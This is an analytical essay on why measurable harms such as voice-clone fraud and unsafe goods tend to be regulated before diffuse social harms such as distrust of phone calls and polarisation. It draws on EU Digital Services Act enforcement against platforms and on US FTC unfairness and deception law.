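# Why measurable harms are regulated before diffuse social harms

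## What separates a measurable harm from a diffuse one?

Governments have had laws, inspectors and fines for fraud, unsafe goods and workplace injury for generations. Damage to public trust, social cohesion or democratic life seems to have drawn fewer binding rules and fewer penalties. One explanation is that officials find it easier to act on what they can measure. On this account, a measurable harm has identifiable victims, a countable loss and a traceable cause. A diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people, or falls on something they share, so no one person can show a clear loss.

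AI systems cause both measurable and diffuse harms, and policymakers have to decide which to address first. Critics say that starting with measurable harms distorts priorities and leaves some of the worst damage unaddressed. Defenders consider it cautious, because a rule against a vaguely defined harm gives officials wide powers and courts little basis for checking them.

### One technology, two kinds of damage

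Voice cloning, in which an AI model imitates a particular person's speech, illustrates both kinds of harm. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered a call that appeared to come from her daughter's number. The Independent reported that she heard her daughter's voice, hysterical, saying she had hit a pregnant woman with her car while texting. Brightwell handed over $15,000, supposedly for bail. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of incidents in which AI systems reportedly caused harm. Its entry, *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), lists financial and psychological harm to a consumer.

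The other damage reaches people who never get such a call. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners on whether a voice was real or synthetic, and compared them with a 2021 baseline. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so listeners now mistake more than a third of real voices for fakes. A listening test differs from a phone call, since people who have been asked to look for fakes are already suspicious and lose nothing by a wrong answer. But that was presumably just as true in 2021, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

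No one can claim compensation for that shift because it has no date, no complainant and no obvious defendant, though it may affect everyone who uses a phone.

### Four properties that come apart

"Measurable" usually stands for four properties: an identifiable victim, a countable loss, a traceable cause, and agreement that the effect is wrong. People tend to leave the agreement unstated because nobody disputes it in a case like theft. The four properties often occur together, so they are easy to mistake for one.

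The harm from air pollution can be measured without identifying its victims. Epidemiologists can compare death rates on dirty and clean days to estimate how many deaths the pollution brought forward, but they generally cannot say which of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

Even fraud losses, which can be counted, often go uncounted. The FBI put losses to "distress scams" with cloned voices of family members at more than $5 million in 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That total depends on victims coming forward, and most do not. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which about one US adult in ten said a scammer had tricked someone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account within the past year. Few of the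 victims had told the federal government or local police.

Unanswered calls are easy to count, but nobody knows how many of them are due to voice cloning. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports that 86% of consumers in a 2026 survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries did not immediately answer calls from numbers they did not recognise. Hiya sells call protection, so it has an interest in the finding. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reported almost the same figure, eight in ten, from a survey of 10,211 US adults in July 2020, before cheap voice cloning was widespread. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so the six-point gap means little. Pew could not say why people were not picking up, but suggested robocalls, call-blocking software and work routines as well as fear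 of scams. Those pressures remain. Pew's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) found that most US adults get scam calls, texts and emails at least weekly.

There is better evidence that fakes can lower trust in principle. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviews experiments on synthetic media. In one, exposure to a deepfake increased mistrust of news on social media, and in another it changed how participants saw real information about public figures. These were short-term effects in experiments, so they don't establish how trust in phone calls has changed.

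Brightwell's case has this problem too. The OECD labels the cloning "pivotal", but the monitor's summaries are machine-written, and two of them describe local coverage that called the use of AI only "likely". Her own certainty doesn't settle the question. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, so a clone could well have fooled her. Perhaps a sobbing stranger on a bad line could have too, a trick that predates voice cloning. The theft is certain but AI's role in it is only probable, which matters a good deal in deciding whether to regulate thieves or voice models.

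Polarisation is the clearest case of disagreement over what counts as a harm. Jun-E Tan, in a 2023 post for the London School of Economics, uses affective polarisation, the hostility that differing beliefs cause within and between communities, as an example of AI's social damage. Pollsters can track it by asking people how warmly they feel towards their opponents, but two people can accept the same survey figure and disagree on whether it shows a harm. Hostility to a party that wants to cancel elections may be a sign of civic health, and many reform movements divided their societies before they won.

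| Harm | Identifiable victim | Countable loss | Traceable cause | Agreement that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by cloned voice | Yes | Yes, but under-reported | Mostly; the AI's part is often inferred | Yes |
| Distrust of phone calls | No | Partly, through surveys | Not so far | Partly; screening calls is also prudent |
| Air pollution | Rarely | Yes, as an estimate | For a population, seldom for one person | Largely |
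| Polarisation | No | Partly, through surveys | Disputed | No |
| Deepfake pornography | Yes | No agreed unit | Usually, though the maker may be anonymous | Yes |

### Whose interest is harmed

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha sorts AI harms by whose interest is damaged. She defines harm as a "wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest", so a setback counts only if it is wrongful. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as someone of colour whom a biased facial recognition system misidentifies. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case all the people of colour the system scans. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large, beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. For example, everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, including people the system never misidentifies.

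Her other two examples have the same structure. When a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters, as in Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, each target may suffer a small wrong, but the damage to the election also affects citizens who saw none of the messages. When officials rely on an opaque system to allocate welfare or detect tax fraud, a claimant may lose a benefit. If no official can explain or justify the decision, the damage to the rule of law also affects people who have never claimed anything.

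Smuha identifies three obstacles that explain why the law handles individual harm better than societal harm. People often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove it (the knowledge gap problem). Those who do know may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit (the threshold problem). And people consent to practices that suit them personally, which can weaken anyone else's attempt to object (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many repetitions that may each be harmless. Many parties contribute to it, from the makers of a system's components to the networks of institutions that use it. Smuha borrows her proposed remedies from environmental law, which faced similar difficulties.

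Tan finds Smuha's distinction between collective and societal harm too blurry and redraws it by picturing society as a network of people. Individual and collective harms damage the people in the network, while societal harm damages the connections between them, including connections between people whom no AI system has harmed directly.

Tan's picture helps explain the harm done by distrust of phone calls. If distrust makes each of us miss a few calls, the harm is diffuse but still only a sum of private nuisances. The harm is more than that when a missed call affects a third person. Pew ran its 2020 survey because health authorities were reportedly struggling to reach people who had been exposed to COVID-19, and it found that people who ignore both calls and voicemails were also less willing to cooperate with contact tracing. An exposed person whom nobody reaches may infect someone who always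 answers the phone. So a diffuse harm is not necessarily a societal one, although people often use the two words interchangeably.

### What an observer can see

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), researchers who catalogue AI failures, instead separate harms by whether a third party could confirm them. They set out this framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In CSET's current wording, tangible harm is "observable, verifiable, and definitive", while intangible harm "cannot be directly observed" or has no material or physical effect. Injury, financial loss and damage to property or the environment are tangible. Bias, rights violations, harm to democratic norms and "loss of trust or belief" are intangible.

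The reason for the split was practical. Across about 100 incidents, CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths but often disagreed on whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-driven camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers at home missed the match. Some people would call that disappointment and others emotional distress.

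The distinction between tangible and intangible harms does not match the one between measurable and diffuse harms. Pollution is tangible under CSET's scheme, though it seldom has a victim anyone can name. Hoffmann and Frase class deepfake pornography as intangible, though its victims are identifiable. The mismatch arises because Smuha's categories concern who is harmed, while CSET's concern what an observer can verify.

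CSET's framework also has a causal test, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The test requires that an entity experienced a harm, or a credible risk of one, that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase explain that a direct link means the harm would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Brightwell's loss passes this test if the voice was a clone. The general distrust of calls almost certainly fails it, given how many people had stopped answering by 2020. The rule is sensible for a database, but it makes a slow harm with many causes very hard to record.

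### A claim that could turn out false

Regulation leads people to measure harms, so the claim that regulators prefer what they can count is too loose to test. Smuha credits European environmental standards with creating common methods for measuring environmental impact. Pollution is easy to measure today partly because governments decided to control it, and a historian who looks only at the present will find that nearly every regulated harm is measurable.

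A stricter version of the claim could be proven false. It holds that, of two harms of similar size, the measurable one gets a binding rule or a penalty sooner. "Measurable" must describe the harm before anyone regulated it. A binding rule is one that carries a sanction, which excludes voluntary codes and statements of concern. The claim would be in doubt if diffuse harms drew binding rules first about as often as measurable ones do.

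Comparing how quickly harms are regulated requires a starting date, and the choice affects the result. The date when someone first documented a harm is more practical than the date it began, since nobody knows when, for example, distrust of the telephone began. But using that date makes regulators of diffuse harms look faster, because it leaves out years of unnoticed damage.

The hardest condition to meet is that the two harms be similar in size. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so distrust of calls would match the $5 million in reported losses to cloned-voice distress scams if it cost each adult two cents a year. At a dollar each, the diffuse harm would be about fifty times larger. Nobody has a defensible figure for this cost, and it is debatable whether distrust is a net harm at all, since people who ignore unknown numbers also avoid some scams.

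Existing scales capture diffuse harms poorly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, as MIT acknowledges. Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges a similar limitation in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* for AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Measuring harm in money makes most diffuse harms look tiny, because so little of the damage involves a payment. Polls of public worry are no better, since worry partly follows news coverage, and harms with a named victim make better stories.

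The most informative comparisons are probably those where the diffuse harm is at least as large as the measurable one on any plausible estimate, because they require the least precision. It is also useful to compare harms that come from the same technology and are handled by the same regulator, because this holds many other factors constant. Neither approach fully solves the problem of comparing the harms' sizes.

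### Where a lag can appear

Four stages separate a harm from a punishment, and delays can occur at any of them. First, the problem has to get onto the agenda, meaning that officials accept it as theirs to deal with. Legislators or regulators then have to write a binding rule. Next, an agency or a private claimant has to bring a case to enforce it. Finally, a regulator or court has to impose a penalty, which may have to survive an appeal.

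Smuha's obstacles affect different stages of regulation. Harm that appears late and out of sight is slow to reach the policy agenda. The threshold problem mostly affects enforcement, because much of the law can be enforced only after an individual complains, and the individual has little reason to. Harm caused by many parties is difficult to penalize because a penalty has to be imposed on someone in particular.

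Taking $15,000 by deception was a crime long before anyone could clone a voice, so Brightwell's case needed no new law, and any delay will come from finding the thieves. No obvious offence yet covers the loss of trust in calls that voice cloning causes. But a legislature may also write a diffuse harm into law quite early and leave a regulator to spend years working out how to prove a breach. The claim that measurable harms are regulated first could therefore hold for penalties but not for rules, and a test that dates only one of them would miss the difference.

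## Which harms have online platforms been penalised for, and how fast?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes close to a proper test of the strict claim. The same article covers unsafe goods and damage to elections, the duties for both began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023, and the European Commission enforces both against those platforms. Any preference for measurable harms would therefore have to appear in the penalties.

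The main duty is risk assessment. Every year a very large online platform, meaning one that about 10% of the EU's population uses each month, must identify the systemic risks its service creates and take steps to reduce them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the four statutory categories, which the act does not rank: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and a mixed group that includes public health, gender-based violence, minors and mental well-being. An unsafe phone charger belongs in the first category and a manipulated election in the third.

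A platform breaches this duty by assessing the risk carelessly or doing too little about it, not just because something bad appears on its service. The Commission therefore has to judge the company's precautions and need not prove any particular injury.

### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission usually starts by sending a platform written questions. It may then open formal proceedings, which means only that it is investigating in depth. If it suspects a breach after that, it issues preliminary findings. The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. Only then can the Commission adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The DSA sets no deadline for reaching that decision.

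In Digital Services Act cases, the deadlines begin after the fine. When the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2026, the company had three months to submit an action plan, and the Board and then the Commission each had a month to respond (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, almost two years after it opened the case.

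A company can also avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, which Peers calls a settlement in effect. AliExpress, another marketplace, settled most of its case this way in June 2025, when the Commission accepted its commitments on matters such as advertising transparency. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) explains that the Commission issued preliminary findings the same day on how AliExpress assessed and reduced the risks from illegal products, which the commitments did not cover. A list of fines therefore leaves out cases the Commission settled by agreement.

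The dates below come mostly from the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, a log of each formal step against very large platforms and search engines. The brackets give the number of months since the case opened, to the nearest month. Cases with no finding are counted up to 6 November 2026, when the Commission last updated the log. The table omits several other preliminary findings, most of them about transparency.

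| Platform and subject | Opened | Preliminary finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertising repository, researchers' data access | Dec 2023 | Jul 2024 (7) | €120 million fine, Dec 2025 (24) |
| Temu: illegal products | Oct 2024 | Jul 2025 (9) | €200 million fine, May 2026 (19) |
| AliExpress: illegal products | Mar 2024 | Jun 2025 (15) | €550 million fine, Jul 2026 (28) |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching | Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, Aug 2024 (3) |
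| Pornography sites: access by minors | May 2025 | Mar 2026 (10) | Pending |
| Meta: users under 13 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 (23) | Pending |
| TikTok: addictive design | Feb 2024 | Feb 2026 (24) | Pending |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | Jul 2026 (26) | Pending |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Apr 2024 | Dec 2026 (31) | Pending |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | Feb 2024 | Nov 2026 (33) | Pending |
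| X: images made with Grok | Jan 2026 | None (9) | Pending |
| TikTok: Romania's 2024 election | Dec 2024 | None (23) | Pending |
| X: illegal content and disinformation | Dec 2023 | None (35) | Pending |

### Where the money has gone

The three fines total €870 million, of which €750 million concerns illegal goods. No platform has paid a fine for damage to civic discourse. On a first reading, this fits the claim.

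The Temu decision helps explain why platforms are easier to penalise over unsafe goods. An independent testing organisation bought products on the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied further data. The Commission objected that Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal items. It did not count injured children, and did not need to, because this claim can be tested by buying products and checking them in a laboratory.

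The European Commission fined AliExpress for the same kind of failure and for doing too little to reduce the risk, according to *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and told the Associated Press that it was considering its options (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

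The X fine fits the claim less well. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X sold its blue tick in a way that misled users about who had been verified, exposing them to impersonation and other scams. It also kept an unreliable and incomplete repository of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted to collect public data. Only the first breach is closely related to a measurable harm. The other two make it harder for outsiders to study what happens on the platform, including any manipulation of elections, so the first DSA fine partly protected their ability to detect diffuse harms.

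X's breaches, like a fault in a charger, are easy to prove. An official can buy a blue tick, search the repository and read the terms of service. The fines so far seem to follow how easily the Commission can prove the breach. This is different from how easily anyone can count the harm, though the two usually go together.

The undecided part of the X case suggests the same thing. When it opened the case in December 2023, the Commission said it would also examine how X handled illegal content and whether its measures against disinformation worked. Peers noted in February 2026 that it had made no preliminary finding on either, and none appears in the log since. If the disinformation inquiry had stalled only because the harm is diffuse, the illegal content inquiry should have moved ahead of it. X's lawyers can presumably argue for a long time about how much moderation is enough for any kind of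 content.

### The Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Five days later the European Commission sent TikTok a request for information, and on 5 December it ordered the company to preserve evidence. Romania's constitutional court annulled the result the next day, relying partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, 23 days after the vote. By comparison, it opened its case against Temu five months after designating the platform. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (European Commission, 2024) quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on the need to act swiftly when it suspects foreign interference.

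So a diffuse harm got onto the agenda faster than unsafe toys did. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), written three days after the case opened, distinguishes a slow "gear" of DSA enforcement, for analysing risks and setting standards, from a fast one for responding to political crises. The case began in the fast gear and has been in the slow one since. In October 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence, and that other European elections could supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

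The Romanian election investigation has gone 23 months without a preliminary finding, which is not unusually long. The Commission took 24 months to reach a finding on TikTok's addictive design and 31 on Meta's scam advertisements. If it reaches one on Romania by the summer of 2027, the election case will have taken no longer than the fraud case. The disinformation part of the X case is better evidence of a lag, because at 35 months it has already run longer than every investigation in the table that produced a finding.

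Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents describing mass disinformation campaigns, allegedly amplified by bots, and TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks that targeted Romanian audiences in 2024. The networks can be counted, but nobody can say how many votes any of this changed. The Commission doesn't strictly have to prove that any votes changed, because the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on elections and a platform can breach it by failing to prepare for them.

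The law limits the chemicals in a baby's toy, but it has no comparable standard for how much coordinated posting a platform may recommend in the week before a vote. The DSA relies on other laws to define illegal content. For goods, those laws are old and detailed, but much disinformation breaks no law.

The courts may also be stricter when reviewing penalties that affect political speech. Amazon challenged the whole regime for large platforms, and the EU's General Court rejected its arguments, including one about freedom of expression. Peers explains that the court took account of European human rights case law, which tolerates more interference with commercial expression than with political expression. Amazon has appealed. If the reasoning survives, a fine over how a platform recommends chargers will be easier to defend than one over how it recommends political videos, so the Commission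 has reason to prepare the second kind more carefully. Any finding would also bear on a cancelled presidential election, so Regnier said that the Commission was not trying to decide who should have won.

### Addictive design moves forward

The European Commission's preliminary findings in 2026 are the strongest evidence that regulators do not simply prefer to act on countable harms. In February the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In July the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it turned to what it calls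 TikTok's rabbit holes. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that responds to a user's interest in sadness, isolation or body image by showing more of the same.

A person who feels worse after months of such videos has no record of the harm and could not easily show that the feed caused it. Yet the fastest result in the table also concerns compulsive use. Peers thought that TikTok Lite, a version of the app with a rewards programme, encouraged social media addiction in children. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and threatened to suspend the programme by interim order. TikTok's commitments became binding 105 days after the proceedings opened.

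Concern for children is probably part of the reason these cases moved when the disinformation case did not. Loyens & Loeff identify the protection of minors, illegal products and addictive interfaces as the recurring themes of enforcement. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also calls children's safety a clear priority. Few people will defend keeping a twelve-year-old awake with notifications, whereas voters disagree about what counts as disinformation. Of the four properties that make up "measurable", agreement that the effect is wrong may matter more here than a countable loss.

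The evidence is also easier to get. Investigators can check whether an app has infinite scroll, or whether a child can enter a pornography site by clicking a button to confirm she is an adult. In March 2026 the Commission found against four pornography sites partly because children could get in this way.

None of these findings has yet led to a fine, but it is too early to conclude much from that. The three fines came 10, 13 and 17 months after the preliminary findings in their cases. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come between December 2026 and July 2027. A fine in that period would be a real exception to the claim that measurable harms are regulated first, while a much longer delay would support the claim if more marketplaces were fined in the meantime.

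### Too few cases, and too much politics

Three fines are a small sample, and they differ in more than the type of harm. Both companies fined over illegal goods are Chinese-owned marketplaces. X is American, and it is contesting the decision in court along with its sister company X.AI and Elon Musk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement. If that pressure slowed cases about speech on American platforms, the table would look much the same as if regulators preferred to pursue countable harms.

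It is hard to tell how much the pressure has mattered. The Commission did fine X, and on 3 December 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against Meta. The Romanian case is also slow, even though TikTok's parent company is Chinese. Pressure could still affect which cases the Commission finishes first, and outsiders cannot see that.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The harm is especially clear because the victims are identifiable and the material is illegal everywhere in the EU. None of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA here, it has little hope of doing so on contested matters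 such as disinformation.

The Commission's case against X, opened in January 2026, is not yet overdue. The Commission has reached a preliminary finding within nine months in only two cases, an earlier one against X and one against Temu. Meanwhile, EU legislators passed a ban on AI tools that undress people, a harm with named victims. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, before the Commission had decided whether X broke the older, more general rule.

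### Guidance on elections

The European Commission has so far issued guidance on elections but no penalties. It first published election guidelines for large platforms in 2024, and on 10 November 2026 it released a draft revision for comment until 23 November. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* lists the proposed additions, which are stronger measures against information manipulation, safer recommender systems, adaptations to generative AI and more protection for candidates.

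Guidelines are not binding and carry no sanction of their own, but they can still acquire some force. Sarah K observes that the Commission increasingly uses its guidelines on the protection of minors as a benchmark when it investigates platforms. Election guidelines could supply part of the standard that disinformation cases lack, particularly if the final text includes measures that an inspector can check. But the 2024 version was already available when Romania voted, and two years later the Commission was still collecting evidence.

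### A harm that Meta counted

Scam advertisements largely have all four properties of a measurable harm. If being countable were enough to bring action, they should have been among the first harms regulators acted on.

Meta had made detailed estimates of the scam advertising on its platforms. The journalist Jeff Horwitz published internal company documents containing them in a November 2025 Reuters investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. Late in 2024 the company projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Staff estimated that the advertisements that looked most clearly fraudulent were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year. They also estimated that Meta's platforms played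 a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to win its advertising auctions, which was intended to deter them. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or roughly $135 million out of $90 billion. A manager noted that this limit also had to cover honest advertisers blocked by mistake. Banning every advertiser the software suspected would do considerable harm to legitimate businesses, but a cap on lost revenue is an odd way to protect them because it applies even when every blocked account belongs to a scammer.

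Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was never a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

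Even if the true share was half the estimate, Meta would have earned about $8 billion from such advertising in 2024. The documents also show that Meta expected regulators to impose penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements. In November 2024 staff compared such costs with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, and concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document records that the leadership decided to act only when regulatory action was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

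The losses fell on people outside the company, and Meta responded differently when part of the damage reached its own business. In 2022, according to the documents, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Ordinary users had less influence. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

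In a second article that December, Reuters reported that Meta had found scams and other banned content accounted for about 19% of its advertising revenue from China. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked for greater efforts against scams everywhere. Meta could measure the problem and knew what worked, but that was not enough to make it continue the crackdown.

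The European Commission opened its case against Meta over deceptive advertising in April 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, to which Meta can now reply. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated footage of public figures who appeared to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission suspects that Meta did not properly assess the tactics scammers kept using or take effective steps to detect their fake accounts. The risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission's suggested remedies include checking who is behind each advertisement and exchanging warnings with banks.

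The announcement gives the number of impressions but no total for the money lost. Impressions measure exposure, so the Commission relied on a proxy even though the harm is financial. The Commission also took 31 months to get this far, compared with nine for Temu. One likely reason is that a tester can take a toy apart and compare it with a legal limit, while an advertisement for a fake investment looks much like one for a real investment until someone hands over money. The Commission must then show that Meta's precautions were inadequate, and there is no agreed threshold for that either.

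The DSA could change the calculation Meta's staff made. If $16 billion was 10.1% of revenue, a fine at the DSA's ceiling of 6% of revenue would have been about $9.5 billion, more than a year's income from the most suspicious scam advertisements worldwide. The Commission has never imposed a fine close to the ceiling. Its largest so far, €550 million for AliExpress, equals about a month of that income.

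## What counts as an injury in consumer protection law?

The European Commission could fine Temu without showing that any child had been injured, because the DSA penalises careless precautions. Consumer protection law in the United States, by contrast, usually starts with the injury. Legislators and courts shaped most of it long before chatbots existed, so officials now have to fit AI harms into tests developed for problems such as furnace repairs and credit reports. Which harms become cases depends on the test and on who is suing.

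### The unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress left "unfair" undefined because any list of bad practices would soon go out of date. In the 1970s the agency used the word against practices it thought offended public policy, which alarmed Congress, according to an FTC speech. The FTC (1980) then sent two senators a policy statement, signed by all five commissioners, that made consumer injury the main criterion for unfairness. In 1994 Congress wrote the core of the statement into law and barred the agency from relying mainly on public policy.

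An injury makes a practice unfair only if it is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC's examples include Holland Furnace, whose servicemen took apart home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts.

The owners' injury was substantial because they paid for things they did not want, and the FTC expects most substantial injuries to involve money. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. The agency once acted against Philip Morris for handing out free razor blades in a way that let small children get them.

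The owners also could not have avoided the injury, because someone whose furnace is in pieces can't shop around. The FTC normally expects shoppers to protect themselves by comparing products and choosing not to buy, and it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that choice. The agency concedes in a footnote that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but most could not afford to.

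Finally, the FTC considers benefits such as lower prices, along with the burdens a remedy would place on society through paperwork, restrictions on information and weaker incentives to innovate. Holding a furnace hostage benefits only the seller. A chatbot that answers millions of harmless questions but gives a few people dangerous medical advice is a much harder case, because its maker can point to large benefits.

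### Small harms to many people

Under the FTC's statement, a diffuse harm can count as a "substantial" injury. The agency wrote that it is not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people" or raises a significant risk of concrete harm. If a company overcharges ten million customers by a dollar each, no customer will hire a lawyer, but the FTC can treat the overcharge as a $10 million injury. Counting small harms together in this way largely deals with Smuha's threshold problem.

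The footnote helps much less when the harm is not a sum of private losses. In Smuha's terms, it covers collective harm but not societal harm. Emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair" either, although the FTC might consider it in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. The FTC compared such a case to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. The agency also refuses to ban advertisements merely because they offend some viewers' social beliefs, which keeps it out of many free speech arguments.

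The distrust of phone calls described earlier would probably fail this test. Missed calls are small harms to a large number of people, but the FTC would have to trace them to a particular company's practice.

The 1980 statement mentions one case that could have involved a diffuse harm. The FTC had received a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants, which then included fluorocarbons, chemicals that scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer. The FTC refused because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying fluorocarbon safety. This division of labour was reasonable, and governments did later restrict the chemicals. But it only works when another body is responsible for the problem, and no US agency is obviously responsible for public trust in what people hear on the phone.

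The history gives some support to the view that regulators should stick to clear injuries. The FTC used its vague unfairness power ambitiously and ended up with a narrower one. According to the FTC speech, the agency then almost entirely avoided using that power in the 1990s. The backlash therefore also kept it from bringing some ordinary consumer cases.

### Deception needs no proof of loss

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to show that anybody lost money, or even that anybody was fooled. State laws are often similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI explains that Florida's courts ask whether a practice is "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek penalties without calculating consumers' losses.

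Rules against deception give officials an indirect way to act on harms they cannot measure. Nobody has a good estimate of how chatbots affect teenagers' ability to think for themselves, but investigators can compare a company's statements about safety with its internal documents. The European Commission's finding on X's blue tick was similar, since it depended on what the tick led users to believe.

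The drawback is that the law then punishes the false statement but not the underlying harm. A company could comply by making fewer promises. Omissions can also be deceptive, so silence isn't a complete defence, but a firm that publishes detailed safety commitments gives its opponents more statements to challenge.

Private customers can sue over deception too, and their claims are strongest when they can show they lost money. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed parts of a proposed class action over Anthropic's marketing but let the rest go ahead, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The suit concerns how much use the top subscriptions to the Claude chatbot include, and the judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading". Subscribers who got less than the advertisement promised can put a price on their loss. A federal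 court would usually reject a claim from someone who has only come to trust chatbots less, because that person can't.

### Who may sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A grievance that every citizen shares equally, such as a complaint that elections have become less fair, normally isn't enough. A widespread injury can still qualify if it harms each person in a concrete way.

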